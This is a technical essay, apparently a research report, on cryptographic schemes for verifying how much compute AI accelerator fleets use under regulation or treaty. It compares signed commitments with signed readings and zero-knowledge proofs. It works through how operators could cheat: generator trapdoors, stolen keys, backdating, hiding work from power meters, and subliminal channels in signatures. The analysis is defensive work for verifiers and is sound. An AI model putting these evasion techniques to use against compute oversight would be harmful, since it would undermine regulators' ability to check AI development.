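The verifier's computing load is just as small for a regulator with a single server, and it matters little to the choice of design unless many parties check the same claim. Blockchains are the usual example, because every node repeats the same checks. In *Optimizing ECDSA Signature Verification*, Marsh describes how the team behind the Sei blockchain tried to replace these checks with proofs. A general-purpose prover took a few seconds per signature, and even with a custom circuit the proof took 200 milliseconds to check. The team went back to making the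 ordinary checks faster. Liu and colleagues' verifier saves time only above about 1,000 signatures, which a fleet of 100,000 chips easily exceeds. But a treaty between two parties has only two verifiers, and saving each of them ten minutes of processor time a month matters very little.

Both sides would probably spend more on getting the software right. Marsh gives the simpler security argument as one reason for returning to ordinary checks. A verifier who accepts a 10-kilobyte proof instead of 3 million visible signatures needs someone to examine the circuit and the software that checks the proof. FlashProve's developers wrote formal proofs of their protocol and a second verifier in the proof assistant Lean, but they do not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all agree.

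## What ties the total to genuine chip readings?

The total depends on a series of steps that starts at the chip's counter, and reviewing the proof software covers only one of them. If any step fails, the total can be wrong even though every check passes. The table lists what the verifier has to assume at each step.

| Link | Signed-commitment design | Signed-reading design |
|---|---|---|
| From the chip's work to its reading | an honest counter | an honest counter |
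| From the reading to a signed record | an unforgeable signature, with the key still in the chip | the same |
| From the records to the hidden total | nobody knows which power of g equals h | a sound proof system and a correct circuit |
| From the total to the limit | the same, plus a sound range proof | part of the same proof |
| From the records to the whole fleet | a complete chip list, and sequence numbers that the verifier reads | a complete chip list, and sequence numbers that the circuit checks |

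### Commitments without signatures

Suppose the operator made the commitments itself. In the example modulo 23, chip 2 had a reading of 3 and a commitment of 12. The operator could commit to 0 instead, with the same blinding value, and get 13. The product of the three commitments would be 12 and would open correctly to a total of 3. The verifier could not detect this, because a commitment to a false number looks just like one to a true number, and binding only stops the operator from changing the number after committing to it.

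A zero-knowledge proof about unsigned commitments has the same gap. Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, describes software that commits to features of a writer's typing and proves they are in the normal human range. The writer controls the computer, so a cheat can feed the software synthetic keystrokes. Against the strongest imitations Condrey tested, the equal error rate was 32.9% at each 30-second checkpoint. At that threshold, the test accepts about a third of the forgeries and rejects about a third of the genuine writers. Condrey relies on 120 checkpoints an hour to compensate for these errors, but someone who can imitate human typing once can probably do it again.

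An operator of accelerators would have an easier task than Condrey's cheat because it would only have to invent a plausible number. The chip's signature prevents this because the operator can't get a number signed unless it came from the counter. The operator could still make its own commitments if it also proved that each matches a signed reading, but that requires a proof about a hidden signature, as in the signed-reading design.

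### When someone knows how the generators are related

In the example, g = 2 and h = 3, and the fleet's commitment is 2^6 × 3^5, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. Since 2^8 leaves a remainder of 3, someone who knows the exponent 8 can write the commitment as a power of 2 alone. The new exponent is 6 + 8 × 5 = 46, which wraps to 2 modulo 11. Any total T and blinding value R with T + 8R = 2 modulo 11 will therefore open the commitment. For T = 1, R = 7 works because 1 + 56 = 57 also wraps to 2. The verifier computes 2^1 × 3^7, gets a remainder of 4, and accepts a total of 1 although the readings sum to 6.

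Every signature in this fraud is genuine, and the operator has not altered any commitments. A range proof doesn't help, because it also relies on binding. With full-sized numbers, the only hard step is finding the number that corresponds to the 8, and the rest takes a few multiplications.

The Swiss Post internet voting system had this flaw, as Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*. Its servers shuffled encrypted votes and proved that they had changed none, using Pedersen commitments with several generators. Each server made its own generators by raising a fixed element to random powers, so it computed the secrets that nobody may know. Security depended on the software erasing them from memory. Lewis and colleagues produced shuffle proofs that passed verification even though the votes had changed, and they point out that no audit of the results could have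 detected this. The system had a formal security proof, but that proof assumed that the shuffle was sound.

The remedy is to derive h from a hash. The parties agree on a public phrase, hash it, and turn the output into a group element by a fixed rule. Modulo 23, the rule could be to square the output, because every square except 0 and 1 has order 11. If the hash gave 7, h would be 3, the remainder when 7² = 49 is divided by 23, and nobody would have chosen an exponent to produce it.

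Lewis and colleagues say every verifier should check this derivation. A cryptographic library's documentation page, *group hash and pedersen*, adds a few simple tests, such as checking that no generator is the identity, equal to another generator, or the inverse of another.

Letting one party pick h is riskier. A manufacturer that chose h as a secret power of g could give the exponent to a favoured operator, who could then claim any total. A verifier would have no motive to help the operator cheat, but if it knew the exponent, it could take an honest operator's opening, compute another with a total above the limit, and accuse the operator of cheating. The readings would stay hidden as long as h generates the group. The operator would have to check this, because if h were 1, for example, the blinding value would have no effect. In a treaty, each state also operates its own fleet, so if both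 used the same chips, the state that picked h could falsify its own total.

### A sound proof and a correct circuit

The signed-reading design needs no generators on the chip, but the trusted setup behind the shortest proofs involves a secret that is just as dangerous. Condrey uses Groth16, which needs a new setup every time the circuit changes. The usual protection is a ceremony in which several parties contribute to the secret, and nobody can recover it if at least one of them destroys its share. A verifier that takes part therefore only has to trust itself. Frigo and shelat's system needs no trusted setup.

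The circuit must also contain the right constraints. A soundness theorem guarantees that the operator knows values satisfying the constraints, but the designers may have left one out. If a fleet's circuit failed to compare positions on the chip list, an operator could count one idle chip 100,000 times and still produce a valid proof. The flaw in gnark, whose circuits accepted several versions of one signature, shows that such mistakes occur in widely used code.

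Bad generators are easier to detect than a bad circuit, because anyone can recompute a hash in a fraction of a second, while a circuit needs expert review. But a bad circuit does less lasting damage, because the operator still has the signed readings and the verifier can request last year's proofs again with a corrected circuit. If someone knows how g and h are related, last year's commitments are worthless as evidence and the chips need new constants.

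### Overflow

The total would not wrap around even for a fleet far larger than the one in the example. A million 64-bit readings sum to less than 2^84, because a million is less than 2^20. With a group order near 2^256, wrapping would take about 2^192 such readings. In a proof circuit with a 255-bit prime, it would take more than 2^190.

The chip's own counter would wrap much sooner. At 10^15 operations a second, a 64-bit counter of single operations returns to zero after about five hours. If a busy chip computed its daily reading by subtracting yesterday's counter value from today's, it would miss four full cycles of the counter and sign a number that is far too low. The signature would be valid, and neither design would reveal the error. If the counter counted in millions of operations, it would take more than 500 years to wrap.

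### Old, repeated and missing records

An operator that stores the chips' records is in much the same position as the untrusted database in Bauer's *Proofs of Zero Knowledge* (2018). If the writer signs each entry together with its label, readers can detect when the database changes an entry, invents one, or files one under the wrong label. Signatures alone don't reveal when it returns an outdated entry, because the old signature is still valid, or when it falsely reports that an entry doesn't exist, because there is no signature to check.

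The epoch label in a chip's records shows whether a reading is outdated, and the sequence number shows whether any readings are missing or repeated. For example, if a chip's readings for the month should be numbered 411 to 440, the verifier in the signed-commitment design can see directly whether 425 is missing or appears twice.

In the signed-reading design, the sequence numbers are hidden, so the circuit must check that each is one higher than the last. It must also check that a chip's first number each month follows its final number from the previous month. Otherwise, an operator could drop the chip's first readings and claim the chip was off. Each month's proof can include a digest of the chips' final sequence numbers, and the next month's proof can start from that digest.

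Withholding readings would be much less useful if chips also signed the counter's running total. If a chip signs a running total of 5,000 and later one of 9,000, the operator has to account for 4,000 whether or not it shows the readings in between. In the signed-commitment design, the verifier can divide the later commitment by the earlier one to get a commitment to the difference. Condrey uses the same division to prove how much time passed between two hidden timestamps. An operator could still withhold the last readings before a deadline, but that work would count towards the next month.

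### Backdating with a stolen key

A sequence number does not show when the chip signed a reading. Suppose an operator realises on day 30 that its fleet has exceeded the limit, and extracts the keys from some of its chips. In the signed-reading design, it could then sign lower readings for the first 29 days, with the correct epochs and sequence numbers. The verifier could not detect the replacements because it has never seen the originals.

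The signed-commitment design prevents this if the operator sends the commitments daily. By day 30, the verifier already holds the records for the first 29 days, and a second commitment for any of those days would show that something was wrong.

The signed-reading design can get the same protection from a daily digest. The operator hashes each signed reading with a fresh random value, combines the results into one short string, and sends it to the verifier. The month-end proof must then show that it uses the readings behind those digests. This takes about two extra hashes per reading. According to Condrey, one hash takes about 250 constraints with Poseidon and 25,000 with SHA-256. A P-256 signature takes 294,000 constraints in gnark, so the digest adds less than 0.2% to that with Poseidon and about 17% with SHA-256.

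Bauer solves the database problem in a similar way, with a separate service that holds a short signed summary of the database's contents. But in that scheme, honest writers publish the summary. Here the operator publishes the fleet's digest, so an operator with stolen keys on day 1 could include false readings from the start. Publishing commitments early has the same limit, because it only stops the operator from changing readings after committing to them.

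The damage a stolen key can do also depends on the design. In the signed-reading design, the circuit can treat each reading as a whole number of zero or more, so a stolen key can hide only its own chip's work, which is at most 0.0026% of the limit in a month. Hiding a tenth of the limit would take the keys of about 3,900 such chips.

In the signed-commitment design, a thief with one stolen key can hide any amount by signing a large negative number. Early publication would not help, because the thief could sign that number on the last day. The operator would have to give a range proof for every reading. With the digit-by-digit method on P-384, range proofs for 100,000 monthly readings would take about 1.7 GB and 48 minutes of the verifier's processor time. Bulletproofs, a newer type of range proof, are much shorter. Condrey fits twelve 16-bit ranges into about 640 bytes, roughly a fiftieth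 of what the digit-by-digit method would need on a 256-bit curve. A verifier who takes key theft seriously should insist on range proofs, even though they complicate the design.

### What a valid signature leaves open

All of this assumes that the signature came from the chip and that the counter was right. A valid signature proves only that someone used a particular key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* makes this point about a system that releases encrypted model weights only to approved hardware. A key an attacker has extracted produces the same valid signatures as one still inside the chip. OPAQUE, the company behind the standard, acknowledges that physical attacks on such chips are real. Its public test suite runs on synthetic certificates and skips the GPU's cryptographic checks, so passing it shows that the logic works but does not test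 the hardware. Tests of a metering protocol would have the same limitation.

This objection applies equally to both designs, and better cryptography cannot answer it. The verifier needs evidence that does not come from the chip.

### Network taps and re-computation

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a procedure that avoids chips both sides must trust. It argues that there is no accepted way to prove that a chip has no hidden flaws. Researchers have built sabotaged circuits by changing only the doping of the silicon, which leaves no added parts for an inspector to find.

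1. Simple devices tap the network links into and out of a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators, and hash all the traffic.
2. The hashes go to the verifier over a fibre that also carries a copy to the operator, who can confirm that nothing else leaves the building.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic and a record of what each part of it was.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated room inside its own facility.
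5. Three small clusters in that room, trusted by the operator, the verifier and a third party respectively, repeat the computation. They release a result only if they agree.

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the fleet. If a fraction p of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

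The draft also argues that totals such as the number of training operations are too coarse to stop covert AI development, which is an objection to metering itself. But its alternative requires far more access, including the verifier's equipment inside the data centre and constant physical monitoring. Important parts of its design are untested. Nobody has yet built the hardwired filter to remove hidden signals from the traffic, and it is unclear whether an operator could explain all the data that leaves its servers.

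### What a power meter can rule out

A power meter requires much less access than network taps. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much hidden work a meter that hasn't been tampered with would miss in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They express this amount relative to the work the chip could do in the same period at full speed in the declared number format.

An operator can cheat the meter because the energy per operation varies. On NVIDIA's A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the data. An operator can run its declared work on data that needs little energy, claim that the data needed a lot, and use the difference for hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power lets the operator hide some additional work.

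If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, the energy limit on hidden work is about 2.13h + 0.26 units. The hidden work must also fit into the remaining time, which limits it to 2(1 − h) units because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. The two limits are equal at h = 0.42, where the meter could miss up to 1.16 units, more than the chip's entire declared capacity. It may be that no real schedule reaches this upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 units in an experiment that drew the same energy as an honest run.

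The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier re-runs the declared work and also knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet determine. If the hidden work must also resemble the two measured transformer calculations, instead of multiplying zeros, the bound falls to 0.071. A narrower range for idle power lowers it to 0.059.

Scaled up to the example fleet, 0.41 units would be about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is more than the monthly limit, and 0.059 units would be about 15% of the limit. This scaling is only illustrative, because Kimpson and colleagues tested single A100s and give no formula for many chips. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter. A meter on the power feed would include cooling and conversion losses, so its bound would be looser.

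### Combining outside evidence with signed counters

Taps and meters can be used alongside signed readings. Kimpson and colleagues expect that tamper-resistant counters, locked clocks or further sensors would tighten their bound. A meter would also make a stolen key less useful. An operator with the key could report zero for a chip that ran at full speed all month, but if that chip had a meter, the formula at h = 0 would allow at most 0.26 units of hidden work, or about 0.05 if the work has to resemble the transformer calculations. The operator would probably object to sending the verifier a power trace for each chip, but the meter could instead send just an alarm when the power and the reading disagree.

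Random re-computation could test the counters directly. The verifier would choose a few readings, and the operator would reveal them inside the isolated room and account for the work behind them. If stolen keys cannot be used to sign negative numbers, an operator that wants to hide a tenth of the limit has to falsify at least 3,900 of its 100,000 monthly readings. A hundred random checks would then include a false reading with 98% probability, though checking a false reading would expose the fraud only if the taps had recorded traffic from the hidden work. If one negative commitment could hide the same amount, a hundred checks would miss it 99.9% of the time.

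## What can the verifier learn beyond the total?

Chip lists, sequence numbers and early commitments make cheating harder, but they also give the verifier more information. How much the operator can still hide depends on the design and on who built the chips.

### What the records show

In the signed-commitment design, the verifier reads the labels on every record, so it knows which chips reported, how many readings each one signed, and for which epochs. Hourly records also show outages. If 500 chips stop reporting in the same hour, they probably share a power supply or work as one cluster, so the verifier has learned part of the fleet's layout without opening any commitment.

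Rial and Danezis prove that a dishonest supplier learns only the customer's fee and the number of readings. Everyone already knows how often a household's meter takes a reading, but with a fleet, the number of readings reveals the number of chips.

In the signed-reading design, the operator can keep the labels hidden. It can also hide the exact number of readings by padding the circuit to a fixed number of slots, say 200,000. A hidden digit marks each slot as used or empty. A used slot needs a valid signature, and an empty one adds zero to the total. The verifier learns only that there were at most 200,000 readings, but the operator has to include the empty slots in the proof.

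| | Signed commitments | Signed readings |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips reported | visible | hidden if the operator wishes |
| Number of readings | exact | an upper bound, with padding |
| Epochs and gaps for each chip | visible | hidden, checked in the circuit |
| Data that the chip itself produced | every commitment and signature | none |

Hiding the fleet's size conflicts with showing that no chip is missing, because a verifier who doesn't know which chips the operator owns cannot tell an empty slot from a busy chip that the operator left out. *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (Haider and Rinner, 2018) avoids this conflict because its application collects readings from volunteers and does not need every sensor to report. In that paper, sensors in phones and similar devices sign their readings, and the device then uses a proof to make the readings anonymous before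 it submits them. A metering scheme needs every chip to report, so someone other than the operator would have to vouch for a hidden list of chips. The manufacturer could sign a padded digest of the keys it had sold to the operator, but the manufacturer would then know the fleet's size.

The signed-reading design has an advantage when the number of chips is sensitive. A cloud company may not want a customer to know its capacity, and a state may treat the number of chips at a military site as a secret. But in the treaty that Daley describes, the secretariat needs the chips' identities anyway, because it compares reported use with chip inventories. Signed commitments would then reveal little new information except the outages.

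### Subtracting one total from another

The readings in the three-chip example were 2, 3 and 1. Suppose the operator opens the total for all three chips, 6, and later the total for chips 1 and 2 alone, 5. The verifier subtracts and learns that chip 3's reading was 1.

In the signed-commitment design, the verifier can subtract the blinding values as well. They are 5 for the fleet and 9 for the first two chips, and 5 − 9 wraps to 7, which is chip 3's blinding value. The verifier then has a complete opening of chip 3's commitment and can prove the reading to anyone. The signed-reading design does not reveal blinding values, but the verifier can still learn chip 3's reading by subtracting the totals.

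An operator would be unlikely to agree to both openings if one verifier asked for them together, so the danger is greater when two parties ask separately. For example, a regulator might receive the total for a data centre while a customer receives the total for the chips it rents. If they share these totals, they can work out how much everyone else used.

Two different weighted sums of the same readings have a similar effect. Microsoft's *Privacy-Preserving Metering for Smart-Grids* suggests that households could release their total consumption as well as their bill, to help with network management and fraud prevention. If electricity costs 1 per unit at night and 3 by day, a household billed 14 for 6 units must have used 2 at night and 4 by day.

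Range proofs reduce the leak because they replace exact totals with inequalities. If the verifier learns only that all three chips together used at most 10, and that chips 1 and 2 together used at most 10, it learns almost nothing about chip 3.

This protection weakens if the verifier can choose each new limit after seeing the last answer. It might first ask for a proof that the total is at most 5. The operator can't give one, so the total lies between 6 and 10. If the operator then proves that the total is at most 8, and then at most 6, the total must be 6. That took three questions, and a few more would reveal the total excluding chip 3.

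The number of questions needed grows slowly with the size of the fleet. Each well-chosen limit halves the range of possible totals, so 87 questions would determine a total below 10^26 exactly. With only 40 questions, 20 about the whole fleet and 20 about the fleet without one chip, the verifier could estimate that chip's monthly reading to within a tenth of the chip's maximum.

The operator can prevent this by agreeing on the limit and the chip list before the epoch starts and answering only one question per epoch. It must refuse every further question, including those it could answer easily. If it refused only when the proof was impossible, the verifier could infer from each refusal that the total was above the limit. An operator with several verifiers has to apply the same rule to all their questions together.

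### When the chip maker works with the verifier

Commitments hide readings only if the verifier cannot predict the blinding values. Rial and Danezis point out that an electricity supplier often provides the meters, so it could choose the seed of a meter's random number generator before installation. The generator computes its random-looking output from that seed, so the supplier could work out every blinding value the meter will ever use. The meter's messages, including its commitments, would still look normal to the customer.

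In the small example, chip 2's commitment is 12. A verifier who knows the blinding value is 5 can compute 3^5, which is 13 modulo 23, and divide the commitment by it. The result is 8 modulo 23, which is 2^3, so the reading was 3.

With full-sized numbers, the verifier would still have to find v from g^v. This discrete logarithm is easy to compute because v is small. An hour's reading fits in 62 bits, so Pollard's kangaroo method, the usual way to find an exponent in a known range, needs about 2^32 group operations. One processor core could do them in under an hour.

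Rial and Danezis concede that their main construction does not protect the customer against this collusion. They describe a modified construction that does.

1. The meter signs the plain reading, any other data that affect the price, and the sequence number. It makes no commitments.
2. The user commits to the reading and the other data, with blinding values of her own choosing.
3. The user proves in zero knowledge that the meter signed the committed values together with the sequence number, which she discloses.
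4. The same proof shows that the supplier signed a price for those values.

The supplier now receives only commitments and proofs that the user made with her own random numbers, plus a sequence number that anyone could predict. Knowing the meter's seed no longer helps the supplier, because it receives nothing computed from the seed. Knowing the meter's signing key would not help either, since a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the reading even to someone who has that key.

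Every reading then needs an extra hidden signature, so the general billing protocol would have to prove two signatures per reading instead of one. The fast protocol, which proves none, would probably lose most of its speed advantage.

For accelerators, the modified construction is the signed-reading design with visible sequence numbers. Proving costs so little compared with running the fleet that the price should not deter an operator who suspects that the verifier helped make the chips.

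### Messages hidden in random numbers

A chip can also leak information actively. Whenever it picks a random number that affects something the verifier sees, it could pick a number that carries a message. Cryptographers call this a subliminal channel.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the idea with a coded message that an inspector may decode before it leaves. If two codings decode to the same text, the sender can use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The inspector finds exactly the agreed text and lets the message pass, but the recipient learns one extra bit from which coding was used.

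Digital signatures can carry far more hidden information. In ECDSA, s = (e + dr)/k, so anyone who knows the secret key d can recover the signer's random number as k = (e + dr)/s. In the earlier example with d = 7, e = 3 and the signature (7, 9), this gives 52/9, which is 10 modulo 19, the k that the signer used. A chip could therefore send the number 10 to anyone who knows d by using it as k. Simmons shows the same trick for ElGamal signatures, whose equation is very similar, and finds that the hidden channel can carry as much information as the open one.

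On P-384, each signature can carry up to 384 bits, several times what a monthly reading needs. With daily signing, the fleet's 3 million signatures in a month could carry up to 144 MB. Hourly signing would raise that to about 3.5 GB. That is too little for the weights of many large models but plenty for encryption keys or a log of every job.

The verifier can use the full channel only if it knows the chip's signing key, which a manufacturer could record when installing it. If the verifier doesn't know the key, the chip can still send part of a message by trying random numbers until the last digits of the signature match that part. Sending ten bits this way takes about 1,000 attempts, or a little over two seconds on Caliptra's signature engine. The chip can do the same with a commitment by trying different blinding values.

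The signed-reading design closes these routes because the chip's signatures never leave the operator's premises, and the operator makes the proof with its own random numbers. A chip could still put a message in the low digits of its reading. This would affect an exact total, but a threshold claim reveals only whether the fleet kept to its limit.

### Leaving the chip no choice

In the signed-commitment design, the operator can control the blinding values through the same shared key that saves bandwidth for meters. The operator, not the manufacturer, must choose this key after delivery, and must recompute every commitment before passing it on. The chip then has no freedom in how it forms the commitment, and a seed planted at the factory is useless. As long as the key stays secret, this solves the problem that Rial and Danezis raise, and it requires no proofs about hidden signatures.

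But the chip's signature could reveal that key. A 160-bit key fits into a single P-384 signature, and a verifier who obtained it could compute the blinding value of every past and future commitment. If the blinding values were independent and random, leaking one would expose only one reading. Controlling the commitments therefore makes sense only if the operator also controls the signatures.

*True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem for the small USB devices that people use to log in to websites. It rejects the design of loading one seed into the device and giving the browser a copy so that the browser can recompute everything the device does. Anyone who broke into the browser could steal the seed and learn all the device's secrets. The objection is even stronger for metering, since an operator who knew the signing key could sign any reading it liked.

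One alternative is a signature scheme with exactly one valid signature per message, which leaves the chip nothing to choose. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) studies signing algorithms that someone has secretly altered. A later version describes attacks that users cannot detect even if they know the signing key, and shows that schemes with unique signatures resist every attack that has to stay undetected. Some unique-signature schemes are fast and well established, but ECDSA is not one of them, because every k gives a different signature. Deriving k from the message by a fixed rule would not reassure the operator, who would need the secret key to check that the chip followed it.

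Dauterman and colleagues instead keep ECDSA and have the device and the browser produce each signature together. The browser learns nothing about the secret key and ends up with either a signature that looks exactly like an honest one or an error. The device needs two scalar multiplications instead of one. With all the system's protections, a login takes 57 milliseconds on the device instead of 23. The method needs new firmware but no new hardware, and websites accept the signatures as they are.

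An operator could take the browser's role for each accelerator. On Caliptra, the extra scalar multiplication would take about 2.3 milliseconds per reading. The verifier's software would not change, but the chip would need more code, which someone would have to certify.

Joint signing does not stop every leak. Dauterman and colleagues exclude timing and other signals outside the protocol from their guarantee. An operator can deal with timing by sending all records at a fixed hour, but failures are harder to handle. A person can throw away a login device that reports an error, so a malicious device can leak almost nothing by failing at a chosen moment. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, however, a few failures look normal, and the verifier sees which chips are missing, so the identity of one failed chip can carry about 17 bits.

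Reverse firewalls are a more general approach. A reverse firewall cleans a computer's outgoing messages in case the computer is compromised. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015) show how to convert any protocol into one with such a firewall for every party. The firewall needs no secret keys, according to the Bristol Cryptography Blog (2016), so anyone can run one, and a cautious user can place several in a row.

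A Pedersen commitment on its own is easy to clean. The operator multiplies it by a random power of h, which changes the blinding value but not the reading. Chip 2's commitment of 12, multiplied by 3², becomes 16, which still commits to a reading of 3 but with a blinding value of 7. However, the chip signed 12, not 16. The operator would have to prove that 16 contains the same reading as a commitment with a valid hidden signature, which again requires proving signatures in zero knowledge.

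A firewall is also another device to protect. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) note that earlier research gave firewalls strong theoretical guarantees, and they examine the weaknesses of real implementations.

### A rival's chips

The idea of subliminal channels comes from arms control. In 1978, the United States considered a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would only have accepted messages with signatures that the United States could not forge. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts the discovery that such signatures could carry hidden data. The first channels held only a couple of bits, but later ones could hold a couple of hundred, and ten are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

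According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), each silo would have had a sealed unit with a cryptographic module built by the Soviets, and experts had already approved the protocol when the flaw came to light. The National Security Agency thought the attack would be easy to prevent in practice. These details are uncertain because they rest on recollections from about 20 years later, and one reader doubts the description of the missile treaty. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) confirms the general problem. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted sensors in the other's nuclear facilities that would report the number of missiles but not their location, and each had to consider how the other's equipment might smuggle data out.

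AI chips could put two states in the same position. If the United States verified a Chinese fleet of American-designed accelerators, the Chinese operator would be sending the United States millions of strings computed by American-designed hardware. A metering chip is also a greater spying risk than a missile sensor, because it may have access to the data that the accelerator processes. The operator could not rule out a hidden function by inspecting the chip. With signed commitments, the operator would need to use its own blinding keys, check every commitment, and use either joint signing or unique signatures. With signed readings, it would only have to keep the chip's output inside the building and write its own proof software.

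The arms-control paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* offers an answer to forgery. The inspecting and inspected states each contribute part of the system that authenticates the data, and each has to trust only its own part. Two states could adapt this by having two modules, one from each side, sign every reading. However, the scheme keeps no data secret from any participant, so it would not keep the readings private. If the verifier sees the second module's signatures, they would also add a second possible channel for leaking information.

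The machine that makes the proof needs the same scrutiny as the chip. An operator that ran its prover on the fleet's own accelerators to save money would again be relying on its rival's hardware for random numbers and intermediate results. Ganesh, Magri and Venturi (2020), in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls for Interactive Proof Systems*, study how a prover who doesn't trust her own computer can still prove a statement to a malicious verifier without leaking the secrets behind it. A state with processors of its own design can more simply run the prover on those slower but trusted processors, since proving a month of daily readings takes at most a few thousand machine-hours.

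## What if the rule is not a plain sum?

The monthly claim counts a unit of use the same on every chip. Real fleets mix chips of different speeds, so an hour on one chip may equal several hours on another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic runs Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD as one shared resource. Dean and Larsen suggest H100-equivalents as the common unit for their disclosures and would have companies publish the conversion ratios. They also devote an appendix to combining data from different chips.

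### Converting chips to a common unit

One way to get a ratio is to divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, as in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Both numbers are public, and signed commitments handle public weights easily. Raising a commitment to the power w multiplies the hidden reading by w:

(g^v h^r)^w = g^(wv) h^(wr).

In the three-chip example modulo 23, suppose the readings are busy hours, chips 1 and 3 are H100s, and chip 2 is twice as fast. The verifier squares chip 2's commitment, 12, which leaves a remainder of 6. Multiplying this by the other two commitments, 2 and 4, gives 48, which leaves a remainder of 2. The operator claims 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 9 H100-hours, with a blinding value of 4 + 2 × 5 + 7 = 21, which wraps to 10. The verifier computes 2^9 × 3^10, which reduces to 6 × 8 = 48 and again leaves a remainder of 2.

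The weights must be whole numbers, so the parties would write a ratio such as 2.274 as 2,274 thousandths and multiply the limit by 1,000. This adds about ten bits to the range proof. The verifier can multiply together all commitments from one type of chip and then raise the product to that type's weight, so a fleet with four types needs only four extra exponentiations. In the signed-reading design, the circuit multiplies each reading by its weight before adding it to the total, which adds at most one constraint per reading.

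### Caps on shares, chips and windows

Dean and Larsen would limit a share instead of a total, and estimate what a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research would achieve. Such a cap can still be written as a weighted sum. If K is the compute that went to capabilities and T is all compute, K ≤ 0.15T means the same as 3T − 20K ≥ 0. The verifier can compute a commitment to 3T − 20K from the two products, and the operator gives one range proof without revealing K or T. A company could support a published, rounded share in the same way. For a figure of 64%, it would prove that K is between 63.5% and 64.5% of T.

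A cap on a share changes how an operator would cheat, because overstating T now helps. The operator could run pointless jobs and call them customer service. The fallback for a lost blinding value counts the chip as having run at full speed, which would also help the operator unless the verifier counted all of that time as capabilities research.

Enforcing a cap on each chip requires a range proof for each reading. Protecting against stolen keys does too, so one set of proofs could serve both purposes. In the signed-reading design, the cap adds about 72 constraints per reading, a tiny fraction of the number needed to check the signature.

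A limit on any seven consecutive days has much less overhead. The verifier multiplies the fleet's commitments for days 1 to 7, then moves to the next window by multiplying in day 8 and dividing out day 1. A 30-day month has 24 such windows, and their range proofs take up about half a megabyte.

Proving the highest weekly total, which a fee might depend on, takes more work. The operator commits to the peak, then proves that no weekly total exceeds it and that at least one equals it, without revealing which. Rial and Danezis include "one or the other" proofs like this last one among their building blocks.

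### Counting training and not inference

A usage counter records how much work a chip did but not what the work was for, so a rule that counts only training needs a label for each reading. These labels are hard to assign. Dean and Larsen count inference as capabilities work when it supports research, for example by generating training data. They also single out customer inference that the company later trains on, so the right label may not be clear until weeks after the chip signed the reading.

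An auditor would have to sign the label that marks a reading as training, or the chip would need monitoring hardware that could recognise the workload, because a proof about the counter can't supply that label. If the labels are public, the verifier gives training readings a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.

A chip that trains and serves customers in the same epoch produces one reading for both. The operator can split the reading into two new commitments whose product equals the signed one. For example, chip 2 has a reading of 3 and a signed commitment of 12. The operator could commit to 2 units of training with blinding value 1, which gives 12, and to 1 unit of inference with blinding value 4, which gives 1. Their product is 12, as required. Range proofs must show that neither part is negative, or the operator could split 3 into −5 and 8. The auditor still has to confirm that the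 split matches the work the chip did.

### Secret weights and products of readings

Nobody knows a feasible way to multiply two hidden numbers using only their commitments. This is a problem for a rule that multiplies two readings, such as busy hours and average clock speed. The same problem arises if the labels are hidden, or if an operator hides the weights because they reveal which chip models it owns.

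The operator can do the multiplication and prove it is correct. Suppose chip 2's reading of 3 has a hidden weight of 2. The operator commits to the weight, squares the chip's commitment, 12, to get 6 modulo 23, and multiplies the result by a random power of h, say 3^4 = 12 modulo 23. The product is 72, or 3 modulo 23, which is a commitment to 2 × 3 = 6. The operator then proves in zero knowledge that this new commitment equals the chip's commitment raised to a hidden power, times some power of h, and that the commitment to the weight contains the same hidden power. Without the random factor, the verifier could try each possible weight until one matched.

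Checking such a proof takes about six scalar multiplications, as many as three signature checks. For 100,000 readings on P-384, that is about a minute of processor time. The same proof works when both numbers are readings in signed commitments, but if the weight is hidden, the operator must also prove that it used the correct weight.

### A tariff with changing rates

Rial and Danezis solve this problem in their general protocol for electricity bills. In their example, the first 3 units cost 2 each, the next 4 cost 5 each, and any further units cost 8 each. A reading of 9 units costs 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 8 = 42. The supplier cannot apply the rates itself, because knowing which rate applies would reveal roughly how much the customer used.

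The supplier instead signs each line of the tariff separately. Each line gives a band, the cost of all the units below the band, and the rate within it.

| Band | Cost of the units below it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 to 7 | 6 | 5 |
| above 7 | 26 | 8 |

The customer uses the last line to compute 26 + (9 − 7) × 8 = 42 and commits to this price. She then proves four things in zero knowledge:

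1. She knows the opening of the commitment that the meter signed.
2. She has the supplier's signature on a line of the tariff.
3. The reading lies within that line's band.
4. The committed price follows from the reading and the line.

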